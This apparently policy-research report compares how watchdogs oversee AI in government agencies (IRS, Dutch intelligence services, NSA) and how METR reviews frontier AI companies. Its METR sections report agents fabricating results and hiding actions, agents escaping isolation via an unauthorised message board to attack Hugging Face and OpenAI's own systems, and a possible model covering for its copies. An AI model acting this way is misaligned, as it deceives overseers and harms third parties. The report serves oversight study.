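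The IRS found the 2024 report's advice on describing its models easier to follow than the advice on evaluating them. The report concerned a pilot that uses AI to choose the sample of tax returns from which the IRS estimates how much tax people fail to pay. The agency has documented which models it considered, what data they use and when staff should update them. It has not finished documenting how to check that an updated model works, or how to decide whether the new sampling method is better than the old one. In May 2025, officials told GAO they had paused the work on checking the models because of other priorities. The unfinished work matters more because a well-documented model can still produce a poor sample.

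In its governance report, TIGTA asked the IRS to speed up its new system for overseeing AI. In March 2025 the IRS instead suspended the expert team and the board that reviewed systems before launch, citing changes in federal policy. It brought back independent reviews in February 2026, but only for high-impact uses. TIGTA had also asked the IRS to use its internet traffic logs to find and block outside generative AI sites that might expose confidential information. That might catch some of the shadow AI that Agriculture's purchasing checklist would miss.

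Chatbots present a similar problem, because the IRS can count how often people use them much more easily than how often they answer correctly. GAO counted nearly 25 million sessions with the agency's voice bots and chatbots in the 2025 tax filing season. TIGTA examined some of the agency's chat services in a separate report, and Bramwell writes in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the IRS had no performance measures for them and that its data were unreliable.

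### Evidence from the reports, and from missing ones

Inspectors general have continued to investigate and criticise agencies. The Agriculture Department's office opened a new inquiry after it lost its inspector general, and criticised the department for rushing. The Small Business Administration's office, led by an appointee of the President, contradicted managers over an anti-fraud programme that the administration was expanding. The Department of Veterans Affairs' office, whose head had recently advised the department's secretary, criticised the use of chatbots. TIGTA issued 37 audit reports and 15 inspection reports between April and September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

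GAO's work strengthens this evidence. It criticised the Small Business Administration's reporting four months before the inspector general did, and it found gaps in the IRS's records six months before TIGTA published similar complaints. If the inspectors general had been hiding serious problems on these subjects, their reports should have been much milder than GAO's. TIGTA has also raised the politically sensitive subject of staff cuts, pointing out in November 2026 that they had happened rapidly and driven out many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*).

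But these were fairly safe subjects politically. The inspectors mostly measured agencies against rules the White House had issued, so a critical report could help the President's staff enforce their own policy. A harder test would be an audit of whether a system the President personally favoured was lawful or accurate. The fraud pilot comes closest, but the inspectors disputed a label without testing the model. TIGTA is also weak evidence of how dismissal affects an office, because it had only an acting head in January 2025.

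Readers cannot tell from published reports which inquiries an inspector general decided not to begin. Suppose an office would normally review ten AI systems over two years, but its nervous new head drops three that are important to the White House. The staff write frank reports on the other seven. A second office has only seven systems worth reviewing, and its staff write frank reports on all of them. The two sets of reports would match in number and tone, although only the first office's head had avoided a subject out of fear.

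The effect could also take years to appear. The President replaced the heads of these offices, but career staff still do most of the work and may finish projects that a previous head approved. A new head has most influence over which projects come next. Annual work plans could provide some evidence of the effect if an office repeatedly dropped planned reviews of politically sensitive systems and kept the routine ones. Internal records of rejected proposals would be better evidence, and Congress could ask for them.

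GAO can fill some of the gaps. The President has some influence over it, because he nominates its head, and Gene Dodaro's term in that post ended in December 2025. GAO also has to cover the whole government. Its audit of AI at the IRS took almost two years, and by the time it came out the IRS had retired some of the systems the auditors had examined.

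## Oversight of AI in intelligence agencies

The US inspectors who audited AI at the Agriculture Department and the IRS had to work from lists the agencies had compiled. The Dutch committee that oversees the country's intelligence services can search their computer systems itself. For some operations, it also monitors the services in real time and can order them to stop. Its record is therefore relevant to proposals for similar access to AI companies.

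The committee has published mostly about large databases and the software that searches them. Dutch and American intelligence agencies also use AI, but they rarely disclose which models they use or what they use them for.

### A committee that searches the files itself

The Dutch committee, known as CTIVD, oversees the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD). It judges whether the services obey the law, while ministers, parliament and the Court of Audit judge whether the services' work is effective.

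According to CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee has direct access to all relevant information and systems, and the services' employees must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. It can also hire outside experts. During Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials kept an awkward document from the Ombudsman. CTIVD's direct access means that an official could not keep a document from the committee simply by leaving it out of an email.

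The committee follows some subjects indefinitely, often without publishing a report. For example, since September 2023 its staff have studied how the services manage their data, and they meet the services' chief information officers every quarter. That work led to an investigation of bulk datasets in 2024. In September 2025 the committee announced a study of AI and automated data analysis.

The AI study is a preliminary step to get a general picture of how the services use AI and estimate the risks to citizens' rights. The committee can then decide whether to examine the legality of particular uses. So even a watchdog with direct access had only begun to map the services' AI by late 2025. Inspectors with access still need time and expertise to find and understand the systems.

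### From approval to supervision

A separate Dutch committee, TIB, checks requests to use many of the most intrusive powers, such as hacking, before an operation starts. TIB reviewed 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025. A temporary law that took effect on 1 July 2024 replaced some of these checks with supervision by CTIVD during the operation. Most of its changes apply to investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes.

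Suppose the AIVD has permission to hack a server that foreign spies are using, and the spies move to another server. Under the temporary law, the service can add the new server to its existing permission and notify CTIVD. If CTIVD concludes that this was unlawful, it can order the service to end the operation, destroy the data, or both. The service can therefore act faster, but it may intrude on someone's privacy before anyone outside the service checks.

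A minister who disagrees with a binding decision by either committee can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. By December 2025 this had happened once, in a dispute between the defence minister and TIB.

CTIVD had never used its power to stop an operation or have data destroyed. In a letter to parliament that month, CTIVD (2025) said that milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could do more. This is plausible, but the committee was also arguing that parliament should keep the power in a new law. It did not give the number of interventions or describe any of them.

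An older dispute gives the claim some support. In December 2023 the committee told the services' leaders that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies lacked a proper legal basis and were unlawful. The ministers disagreed. The temporary law's binding powers did not cover these partnerships, so the committee wrote to parliament in February 2025, and the services later said they were drafting rules for them. The ministers may have been right about the law, but neither side could get a quick court ruling.

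The part of the temporary law most relevant to AI is still untested. It gives CTIVD binding supervision of the services' automated analysis of metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, from communications they intercept in bulk. As of December 2025 the services had not begun this analysis, because they and the two committees disagreed about the scope of an older provision.

### The cost of continuous checking

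In 2022, the government promised CTIVD ten extra posts to handle its new duties. The committee had no room for the new staff until April 2025, when it moved into a second, temporary building. It did not carry out all its binding supervision until 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. During those 15 months, the services could use some of their new powers without the full supervision parliament had intended.

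The committee listed budget, buildings, computer systems and staff as the requirements for continuous checking, and asked the government to provide them when it sets up the next supervisor. It did not give a total cost. A supervisor of AI would also need people who can test models, and they are expensive and hard to recruit.

Working closely with the services could also make the committee less independent. The committee comments on their plans early and helps train their new employees. This can prevent illegal practices, but inspectors may find it harder to condemn a system if they raised no objection at the planning stage.

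The government plans to merge the two committees into one body that would approve operations, supervise them and handle complaints. Both committees support this, since they increasingly need to share information about the same operations. But the new body would sometimes judge an operation it had approved. CTIVD acknowledges the risk of apparent bias and points to foreign overseers that have organised their staff to reduce it.

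### Bulk data and improving models

A bulk dataset is a large collection of personal data, mostly about people the services are not investigating and never will. It might contain phone subscribers' details or airline passengers' journeys. The committee had direct access to the services' systems, but its investigation of how they use such data still took 21 months. Its staff searched the systems, interviewed employees, and followed a sample of datasets from preparation to deletion.

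CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), completed in June, concludes that the legal safeguards are adequate but that the services often fail to apply them. Some employees could see restricted data without permission. Most of these cases came to light because the services found them and reported them to the committee, rather than through the committee's direct access.

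Direct access was probably more useful for finding a fault in the services' logs. If an analyst searches a restricted dataset in March, and the analyst's job and the access rules then change, an inspector in December can see that the search took place but may be unable to tell whether the analyst had permission at the time. The logs also do not distinguish between looking up data and using it for something else, so an inspector could struggle to tell from them whether somebody had used a dataset to build a model.

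This gap matters because some departments used bulk data to "support" the services' work, which can include improving models or software. They had exempted these uses from the normal rules on how long to keep data, how much to remove and who may see it. The committee found no legal basis for the exemption and ruled the practice unlawful, though it accepted that the services limited the intrusion by letting only a few employees see the data. It suggested that parliament could create a legal basis, with safeguards, if the services need to use data this way.

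The digital rights group Bits of Freedom goes further in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), writing that the services appear to be training their own AI on citizens' data. The suspicion is reasonable, but a "model" can also be a simple statistical formula.

The committee found no sign of improper algorithms in the datasets it sampled. This is only mildly reassuring, because analysts used those datasets to look up specific details, such as the owner of a phone number. The committee did not examine a complex model that searches for unknown suspects, which would carry a greater danger of bias or error.

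The ministers accepted most of the 13 recommendations, in whole or in part, in their reply of 1 July (AIVD and MIVD, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, 2026).

### American audits that the public cannot read

In 2019 the inspector general of the US intelligence community warned that little was being invested in the oversight of AI. Inspectors announced the first major AI audit at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in August 2020 and dropped it in July 2021, according to Inside Defense. A month later the agency's inspector general restarted it jointly with the Defense Department's inspector general, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021).

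The inspectors finished their evaluation in October 2022. The web page for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) labels the report classified, but also says a copy is available in the department's freedom of information reading room. A summary in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) says the agency needed a better inventory of its AI and clearer rules for documenting AI tools. The inspectors made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department. The summary does not say what the tools did or whether they worked.

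Congress then required inspectors general across the intelligence agencies to audit AI. They had to check whether agencies were following the law's AI policies, but also whether anything was holding up the adoption of AI. The public can learn very different amounts from their work:

| Audited body | What the inspectors have made public |
|---|---|
| NSA | The audit's aims and one sentence of findings |
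| Defense Intelligence Agency | The audit's aims and the number of recommendations (ten) |
| FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office | A report finding that both were at an early stage, and that the FBI had an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory |
| Energy Department's intelligence office | A finding that the Director of National Intelligence had defined only one of the law's 13 AI requirements |

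NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) says in a sentence that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI, though its arrangements were still developing. Readers cannot tell whether the NSA had fixed the gaps that inspectors found in its inventory in 2022. The one-page summary of DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025) contains no findings.

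The DOJ Office of the Inspector General published basic facts about the FBI's AI policy and inventory. The NSA has more sensitive methods to protect, but it could probably disclose as much about its own policies without helping an enemy. No single agency could fix the problem found at the Energy Department, where the intelligence office was waiting for instructions from above, according to ExecutiveGov.

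The NSA's inspector general reported no attempts by the agency to restrict access to records, so secrecy apparently did not stop the inspectors from working. But the public cannot follow the results, because the public list of open recommendations gives a date and a reference number for each, but not what the inspectors asked the agency to do. In March 2025 the NSA had 228 open recommendations, including at least one from March 2011.

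### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is another American body that can examine secret programmes. It is part of the executive branch but is supposed to be independent, with five members from both parties. It has a small staff and can give advice but not orders. The board had begun to examine AI, for example in a report on facial recognition at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers.

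In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), leaving one Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open new projects or close existing ones, although its staff could continue work that the members had already approved. In May a federal judge ruled that two of the dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the board had no quorum in September.

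By April 2026 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still had only one member, Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. That month the board published a staff report supporting Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their messages to Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, telling people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules that the full board had adopted in October 2024.

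The staff's conclusions may be sound, but a board with one member cannot publish a dissent, as a board with members from both parties can. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence learn from a dissent that somebody who has seen it disagrees.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI makes secret government harder to control. Secrecy is the first black box, because it hides decisions from most of the people who would normally check them. The AI model is the second, because even its users and programmers often cannot explain its results. This makes it harder for overseers to judge whether a decision was lawful or sensible and who was responsible for a mistake.

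Secrecy and opacity are worse together than either is alone. Suppose a model picks 200 suspects from a million travel records. If the model were opaque but its results were public, outsiders could count how many of the 200 were innocent, much as Chicago's inspector general counted what police found after gunshot alerts. If an analyst had picked the 200 in secret, an inspector with security clearance could ask the analyst why. When the model is both secret and opaque, outsiders cannot count the mistakes and the inspector cannot get a full explanation.

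Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, finds the argument persuasive and gives further examples from Deeks's book. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a model, and members of Congress may not know that an important intelligence report relied on AI.

The Dutch committee can see past the services' secrecy, so it could learn a lot about a model without knowing how it works internally. It could check what the services later discovered about the 200 suspects the model picked and compare them with people it did not pick. An opaque model is therefore a smaller obstacle for an overseer who can see its results than Deeks's argument suggests.

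That comparison depends on good records, but the Dutch services' records have gaps. Besides the faults in the logs, the committee found that the services could do more to trace which facts in their intelligence reports came from which bulk datasets. Intelligence agencies also often never learn the truth about a suspect, since someone who does nothing suspicious for a year may be innocent or careful. The committee has not yet published a judgement on an opaque model, so its practice shows what an overseer could do but not how well that would work.

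Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk AI in national security and require agencies to report on it, partly on the model of the rules for covert operations. Patel supports more reporting but points out that a covert operation is a separate event that an agency can report, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results. Continuous supervision, as practised in the Netherlands, suits these systems better because inspectors can take samples whenever they like, without waiting for an agency to decide that something is worth reporting.

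Deeks also hopes that foreign allies will restrain American agencies, since the allies have information and cooperation to offer. The Dutch case suggests that allies' watchdogs, at least, can do little to help. The Dutch watchdog, CTIVD, cannot investigate what another country does with data that the Dutch services share, and it may not discuss secret operations with that country's overseers.

### What secrecy keeps outsiders from judging

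Outsiders can judge some of CTIVD's work. Its public report on its bulk data investigation describes every illegal or careless practice it found, and there is no secret version. This is good evidence that the committee is willing to criticise the services in public.

The public cannot judge how much the Dutch oversight committee misses, or how well its private interventions work. One of its reports, on the AIVD's conduct towards a man named Nissi, went only to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret. The oversight committee also investigates some of the services' digital security work every year without publishing the results. If a service corrected a biased model after talking privately with the oversight committee, the public could not tell whether the committee had ever noticed the bias.

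The committee could reduce this problem without revealing any operations. It could publish how many concerns it raised privately each year, how many involved AI, and how often the services changed what they were doing as a result.

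## What outside reviewers of frontier AI companies can see and do today

The Dutch intelligence committee has a legal right to search the services' computers. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined several AI companies in 2026 by invitation, on terms it agreed with each. It studied models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI, and placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The systems were large language models, many running as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

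### Laws, bills and a pledge

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws on frontier AI. The Illinois law will require yearly audits, but only from 2028. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers of general-purpose models.

Members of the US Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. The FRONTIER Act would provide for independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that audit a developer's safety practices. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

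According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge is so general that it could mean letting an evaluator read one report or giving it an office inside the company, and METR has worked in both ways at Anthropic.

### A month with four companies' internal models

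A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it, so a review of public products would miss some of the most capable systems. METR ran a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026 to assess whether agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. All four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

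The Decoder reported that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' wishes, for example by making up results or trying to hide what they had done. This is good evidence that such behaviour happens inside these companies, but not of how common it is, which also depends on how many tasks the agents performed.

The pilot was also a snapshot. Less than four months after it ended, OpenAI's agents caused a much larger incident.

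### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI gave many AI agents a cybersecurity test. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on an independent investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms in unusual detail.

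The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. METR's first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited the investigators back for two more days. Their second draft pointed out gaps, and OpenAI gave them another two days and a much larger set of records.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. That search could easily miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. On the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

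The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR could not test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

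### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

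The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had listed all three subjects in an earlier proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR also wanted investigators to establish which safeguards were active during an incident. The agreed scope at OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

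OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But after that date the agents compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. This affected METR's evidence as well as its scope. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had enough control to change or delete messages fairly easily. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the records significantly, but could not rule it out.

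### Checking the records with AI

METR checked whether OpenAI's data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

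This was a good check, but it had limits. If investigators traced 98 of 100 messages, for example, the true share of all messages that could be traced could plausibly be anywhere from 93 to more than 99 per cent. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the comparison also could not reveal activity missing from both.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Even if the transcripts had averaged one million tokens each, three people reading full-time would have needed about 11 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

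METR used GPT-5.6 Sol in its analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR did not catch the model lying in the analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR did find mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's action without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive.

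Using another company's model would have reduced the risk of a model covering for copies of itself, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, though it might have made more mistakes.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. METR could not spend this on salaries, so it had less reason to please OpenAI than if it had taken a fee. But OpenAI controlled how fast the investigators could work by limiting how many tokens they could use per minute. It raised the limit from 40 million on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

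### OpenAI's right to redact

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version had more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

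OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. Agencies comment on draft audits too, but an inspector general has a legal right to return whatever the agency thought of the last report, while METR needs another invitation. METR acknowledged that it had considered this while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, because a company that regretted letting investigators in might deter other companies from admitting them. METR stood by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

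OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report on the incident, which METR did not see before publication.

### From one document to desks inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older, weaker terms. They saw only the internal version of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped METR from publishing it, but did neither. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

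A company's veto makes such reviews less informative even when it goes unused, because the public can't tell whether the company blocked others. If a company commissions five reviews and blocks the two worst, the public sees three favourable reviews, just as it would if the company had commissioned only three and all were favourable.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It gave up its veto but kept the right to redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data, confidential legal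 advice and details of its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say publicly whether it considers them justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its own examiner, METR. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the companies they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

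### Evidence that METR saw but could not publish

The first major assessment after the announcement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, a company's systems could gain capabilities faster than outsiders expect.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 137 person-days of work, compared with 18 on site at OpenAI. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR again took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models.

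METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If both central estimates are right and the causes add up, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

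The public can examine only part of the evidence that outside reviewers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could learn a lot from a detailed account of which research methods work.

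But the redactions make METR's conclusion hard to check. The main public measurement, based on test scores, suggests that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Anthropic could let a second evaluator see the same evidence, which would test METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors.

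The terms of this assessment also seem to let Anthropic redact more than the terms it announced in October. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the announcement limited redactions to narrow categories the company had defined in advance. The work began two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. If Anthropic keeps the broader right, it can withhold much more than its announcement suggested.

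METR was able to publish an awkward finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had seen a private version of the company's report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The public learned of this 113 days after 15 July, and METR had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

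### Incidents that a company reports itself

Outsiders often depend on a company to tell them that something has gone wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One of the incidents became known two months late. Such a delay could mean that the company was slow to notice the incident, which better monitoring would help to fix, or slow to report it, which a reporting deadline would help to fix.

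An earlier disclosure by Anthropic shows that outsiders can check some things but not others. When the company assessed a group of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it published a transcript so that other researchers could build on its analysis. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after the company edited the transcript to make clearer that the situation was real. The company nevertheless judged that the models had stayed within a narrow scope and were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

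Other researchers can use the transcript to challenge Anthropic's reading of that incident, but not to find incidents that Anthropic missed or chose not to describe. An evaluator with regular access to the company's records might find some of those, though only if it has time to look.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

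The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

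Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told it something that company policy did not allow. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what he shared and what the policy said. METR's August report described OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and collaborative, which suggests the company supported the investigation at the time but does not show whether Korbak broke a rule.

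Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. An engineer who is unsure what he may tell METR has good reason to say as little as possible. Clear written rules would help, particularly if they protected employees who answered an evaluator's questions in good faith. In Australia, federal officials now have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, so they have less reason to fear that cooperation will count against them.

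### METR's arrangements compared

METR could not order a company to change anything under any of these arrangements. If it found a problem, it could tell the company and publish whatever the terms allowed.

| | Four-company pilot | OpenAI incident | Review of Anthropic's August risk report (misalignment section) | Research assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who let METR in? | Each company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
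| Who paid? | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | No fee; about $400,000 in free model use | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | No fee; free model use |
| What could METR see? | Internal models, raw chains of thought and other private information | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers | One internal report | Internal data, about 15 interviews and a private risk report |
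| How long or how often? | One month | Six days over three visits | A single review | Eleven weeks |
| Did it cover internal use of AI? | Yes | Yes, during a company test | Only through the company's report | Yes, in research |
| What could the company keep out of print? | Some information, with important redactions noted | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | The whole review | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had made redactions |

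## What the cases have in common and what carries over to frontier AI

In each case below, a watchdog examined a system that a government agency had already put into use.

| System | In use from | First fault reported | What changed | What the watchdog could see | Could it order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | April 2017 | Scheme ended in 2019 | Documents the departments supplied | No |
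| Chicago's risk scores | 2012 | January 2020 | Police had shut it down in November 2019 | Police records and staff | No |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | 2018 (main contract) | August 2021 | City stopped using it in September 2024 | Dispatch and street-stop records | No |
| New York police technology | No single date | 2022 | Stricter law in April 2025 | Policies and staff | No |
| UK benefit advances model | May 2022 | 2023 | Fairness results published in July 2025 | Internal papers and officials | No |
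| Dutch crime forecasts | 2014 | 2022 | Police began phasing it out in December 2025 | The model and its documents | No |
| OxRec, Netherlands | 2018 | July 2025, in private | One error fixed in autumn 2025; paused in February 2026 | Source code, records and staff | No |
| US veterans' chatbots | By October 2025 | January 2026 | Safety centre joined the AI subcommittee by June 2026 | Records, staff and incident database | No |
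| US Agriculture Department's AI | By 2024 | May 2026 | New procedures promised by December 2026 | Agency records | No |
| Dutch intelligence services' bulk data | No single date | June 2026 | Ministers accepted most recommendations in July 2026 | The services' own systems | In some operations |

Faults came to light slowly. Of the six systems with a clear starting date, three ran for seven years or more before a watchdog reported anything wrong. The real delays are probably longer, because the table leaves out faulty systems that no watchdog has examined.

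Change usually took another two or three years, and the watchdog was rarely the only cause. Courts, elections, new laws and the agencies' own reviews also contributed. Promises could come much sooner. Dutch ministers, for example, accepted most of the intelligence committee's recommendations within about a month. Of the agencies that changed something in practice, those responsible for OxRec and the veterans' chatbots were the quickest. Inspectors had warned both before finishing their investigations.

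Deeper access did not reliably produce better findings. Chicago's inspector general learned a lot about ShotSpotter from ordinary dispatch records, while the Australian Ombudsman had the key legal documents and did not follow up on them. Watchdogs did best when they calculated or counted something themselves. Limited access was a problem mainly when outside suppliers were involved. For example, the Dutch passport office could not tell auditors which features of a photograph its software used.

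### Access

A US inspector general's right to an agency's records depends on both belonging to the same government. A company can challenge a search or a demand for documents in court, and the law protects its trade secrets. Subpoenas to vendors must also concern the agency's work. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs could therefore probably demand Microsoft's documents about Copilot Chat, but not a developer's records on a model that no agency has bought, such as one the developer uses only internally.

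A legislature could make access a condition of doing business. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) suggests a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. For now, companies control access. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that evaluators get access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. It calls for multi-year contracts that commit companies to provide money and access, including access to unreleased models.

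Reviewers would also need different material because a language model, unlike OxRec, has no published formula to check its answers against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what auditors might need instead, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, staff interviews and records of how the company used its computing power. It also recommends that auditors test versions of a model without its safeguards, to give an idea of the worst it could do if they failed.

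Every outsider with this access is another target for spies. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on company premises with company equipment, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. But a company that owns the equipment may be able to watch the tests and prepare for the next ones, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe.

### Independence

The President easily dismissed US inspectors general in January 2025, but he had to do it openly and defend the dismissals in court. A company that dislikes its outside reviewer can simply let the contract end and hire another reviewer.

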